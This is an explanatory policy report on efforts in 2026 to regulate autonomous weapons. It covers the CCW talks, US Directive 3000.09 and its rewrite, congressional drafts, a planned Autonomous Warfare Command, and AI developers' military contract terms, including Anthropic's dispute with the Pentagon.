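No treaty yet gives inspectors broad access to military software or targeting records, and none contains a general version of any of the three rules. The 1997 mine treaty comes closest, since it bans anti-personnel mines, a simple kind of autonomous weapon that its victims trigger. Some governments and companies have adopted their own rules, but most are weaker than they sound.

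| Instrument | Status | Closest of the three rules |
|---|---|---|
| CCW conference decision, November 2026 | Adopted by consensus | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Policy since 2012; the president ordered a rewrite in June 2026 | Performance standard, without a fixed pass mark |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill, June 2026 | Proposal | Performance standard plus supervision; human approval for nuclear launches |
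| Anthropic's terms for military use | The Pentagon refused them | Human approval rule, until AI is reliable enough |
| OpenAI's terms for military use | The Pentagon accepted them | None beyond what law and Pentagon policy require |

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution urging CCW members to start negotiating an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it and nine countries abstained, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

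That total overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats later told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye were among the countries resisting binding rules. None of those four had voted against the resolution. A better guide is a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots during the November conference, which found 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, though Jurist describes them as at least open to negotiating one. Neither figure shows how many governments would accept a ban on targeting people, since a binding treaty could contain much milder rules.

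Before the conference, supporters of a treaty disagreed mostly about how quickly to negotiate it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol, which is a treaty attached to the CCW, like the ban on blinding lasers. A cross-regional group of seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

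When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other countries continued the talks informally to get around its veto, and early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a writer who favours a treaty, describes what happened to the wording after that.

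| When | What countries would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or perhaps "consider and formulate", a protocol or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
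| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium, Austria and other supporters of a treaty gave way in the last hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico they did so because they feared leaving with nothing.

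Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited its earlier paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia is right that existing law applies, but governments disagree about what that law requires. For example, they have not settled whether a commander can meet the duty to verify a target before the weapon has found one. A new treaty could settle that question without creating a new principle.

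The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it appears, because a mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's own proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty in 2024. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal. The CCW's new mandate names neither a protocol nor a prohibition, so the experts could fulfil it by writing a voluntary code.

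Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". He has a point, because the experts' previous mandate covered only *elements* of an instrument, and the group may now write a complete text. Stop Killer Robots replied that the diluted mandate delays prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people. That can also be true, because the group need not include any ban in the text.

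The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028, draft the text, and recommend whether it should be binding. France has called for a "hybrid document" that is partly binding, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Any of the CCW's 128 members can block what the experts recommend in 2028.

Løvold concludes that countries wanting binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Countries negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions this way. A similar treaty could ban machines from targeting people even if the United States and Russia did not consent, but it would not bind either country. The withdrawals from the mine treaty also suggest that Russia's neighbours would be reluctant to join.

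### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 has more immediate effect than anything in the CCW talks. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," which is not the same as requiring human approval. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

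An officer who studied a valley and then released drones to search it for enemy soldiers might therefore comply with the directive, although both the ban on targeting people and the human approval rule would forbid the attack. Before any American officer could do this, the drones would normally have to go through a special review:

1. **Before formal development**, three officials must approve the project: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They consider whether the design allows for human judgement and whether there are adequate plans for testing.
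2. **During development**, testers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
3. **Before the military uses the weapon**, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

The U.S. Department of Defense says this review is in addition to the testing and oversight every weapon needs. Some weapons are exempt from the review, including many that defend bases and ships against objects.

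Of the three rules, the directive most resembles a performance standard, since it permits a weapon if officials are satisfied with its tests and its legality. But it sets no maximum error rate. If a drone had attacked one in every 200 surrendering soldiers during its trials, the officials would have to decide whether that was good enough. They all work for the department that wants the weapon, whereas a strict performance standard would need an independent regulator.

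The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an "urgent military need". Congress has gradually required the department to disclose more. The fiscal 2025 defence law requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons the department has approved or deployed, including any with waivers. Under the 2026 law, the department must notify Congress within 30 days of granting a waiver and explain in an unclassified document which weapon it covers, why it was granted, and how long it will last.

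These notices inform Congress but give it no power to stop the weapon, which could already be in use when the notice arrives. Basumallik and colleagues found another gap in the 2026 law. If the department expected a waiver to last six months and then kept it for three years, the law would not require it to tell Congress about the extension. They suggest requiring regular updates.

### The order to rewrite the directive

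President Trump's June order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, requires the Pentagon to rewrite the directive by early September and to review it every year. The stated reason for the yearly reviews was how quickly AI is improving. The order also told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

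A yearly review is reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly. Test results for image-recognition software from 2023 may be useless by now, and an updated directive could reflect new testing methods. But officials might also use the rewrite to reduce testing. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the 2023 directive ensured that weapons worked as intended, stayed within a set area, could be stopped, and resisted enemy manipulation. He asked what would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

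In his January 2026 AI strategy, which contains the phrase "speed wins", Hegseth had already treated moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. That position is harder to defend for software that selects people to attack than for software that schedules truck repairs, where a mistake causes a day's delay and the risk may be worth taking.

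The directive is only department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The 2024 defence law requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of any change. Writing the main requirements into law would make them harder to remove.

### What Congress proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would put the directive's review process into law. It would also add some of the design requirements that would suit a base's defences, such as supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected each target. Liang reports that systems would also need a fail-safe way to switch to manual control, and that controllers would need adequate data to monitor them.

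The draft was much less strict than Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) makes it sound. It would have barred the military from applying lethal force with AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from the directive and does not require a person to approve each target. The committee's text largely followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight", so the committee was not seeking fewer autonomous weapons.

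Another phrase in the draft, "ultimate human responsibility", also appears in Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would apply to AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons. The phrase addresses the worry that nobody would be to blame when a machine kills, but a commander can be responsible for a weapon without choosing any of its targets.

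The requirement for supervision could have had a larger effect. A law that required a person who could stop the weapon in flight would ban drones that search for targets beyond radio contact. But the draft required "intervention or termination", and the Pentagon might argue that a timer that ends the search after 20 minutes counts as termination. Lawmakers who wanted to keep a person on the loop would need to require one explicitly.

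The draft was clearest about nuclear weapons. It would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one, in effect requiring human approval for this one type of attack. It would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

The House version gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and specified less, but it did require procedures for identifying which people were responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. It also called for guidelines on AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those guidelines would cover targeting support software, which a rule limited to autonomous weapons would leave out.

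### Who would do the testing

The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that autonomous weapons function as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and are robust enough to minimise failures.

The administration's budget request for the same year proposed cutting the testing office's funding by two-thirds. The armed services run most tests, while the office reviews their plans and checks their results. A cut would therefore mainly weaken the part of the process most independent of the weapon's developers. If it also reduced a programme of 3,000 trials to 1,000, testers who saw no errors could be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate was below about 3 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 1,000.

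On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal 2027, which Congress still had to pass. It was based on the committee's June draft and the bill that the House passed in July. Basumallik and colleagues had warned that any final rules on autonomous weapons might differ substantially from both. Besides the counter-drone standards, the negotiated text from the U.S. House of Representatives has sections on autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, regional test hubs, and a repository for testing and evaluation.

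### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is planning a headquarters to get many more unmanned weapons into use. On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. The command is still being planned, despite some reports that it already exists. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability.

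A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee favoured one in June, describing its draft as "permitting" a command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to the November memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

The name could mislead people about what the command would do. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities", and a remotely piloted drone is unmanned but not autonomous. An army could put all its drones under such a command and still follow the ban on targeting people or the human approval rule.

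The new command's structure could still affect how strictly the Pentagon applies the existing review. The armed services currently develop and buy most weapons, and combatant commanders use them in war. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", and officials plan to talk to Congress about its powers to buy weapons. If one organisation did both jobs, it could help units in the field get faults fixed quickly, but its commander would also have strong reasons to want weapons approved fast. This makes it more important that the people who judge the tests work for someone else.

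### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The most public argument about these rules in 2026 was over Anthropic's contract with the US military. The contract barred the use of Anthropic's Claude language models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and in late February Hegseth gave the company a deadline to agree.

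Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He was not supporting a permanent ban, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. He accepted partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

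Anthropic's position was a temporary version of the human approval rule. It wanted people to stay involved because of how the machines performed, and it could change its position if they improved. Its position did not depend mainly on the kind of target, so Emil Michael's example of a laser shooting down drones was awkward for the company. A laser that hits only drones poses little of the danger that Amodei described. A term that prohibited only weapons that select people as targets would have avoided this problem.

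Amodei's statement did not specify an error rate at which the models would become reliable enough. Setting one would have been hard for a general-purpose model, which might read a radar report in one system and pick a face out of a video in another. Without one, the Pentagon had no test that its engineers could try to pass.

The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide which lawful uses to allow. There is a good democratic argument for this. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and an army cannot easily plan around a supplier that might object to a mission. But a company is normally free to decide what it sells, and an engineer who thinks a product will fail in some uses has good reason to say so in the contract. The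 argument is also weaker where the law is unsettled, because "any lawful use" then means any use that the government's own lawyers consider lawful.

### The blacklisting and the lawsuits

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". The government had mainly used such powers against suppliers it feared a foreign enemy could exploit. The designation restricted other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

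Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, finding that the company was likely to show that they were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling decided whether the military should use AI in autonomous weapons.

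The government has since applied its position to the whole industry. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts, "for default or for convenience", with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). When an agency ends a contract for default, it treats the supplier as having failed to perform, which can hurt the supplier's chances of winning other government work. A company that shares Anthropic's concerns therefore risks losing government business if it insists on such limits in a contract.

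### What other developers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline passed. The agreement allowed all lawful uses. OpenAI also published a clause barring its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and said later changes in policy would not loosen this restriction.

The clause might still allow an autonomous weapon that had passed the senior review, because the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to control each attack. The human approval rule would need different wording, such as "the model will not select a target unless a person approves that target before the attack".

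OpenAI also relied partly on a technical limit. It agreed to provide its models only through the cloud, and argued that fully autonomous weapons would need software running on the weapon itself. The limit would stop a drone that has lost its radio link from reaching a model in a distant data centre, but it is a much smaller obstacle for a gun on a base with a buried cable. It also does not prevent anyone from using a model to suggest people as targets for an officer to approve, which seems closest to how language models are now used in war.

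Elon Musk's company xAI also agreed to let its models be used for any lawful purpose on classified systems. Google reportedly followed in April. Under the reported terms, its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto the government's lawful decisions. As in the directive, "appropriate" leaves open what oversight is required, and a supplier without a veto has little say in what the Pentagon decides.
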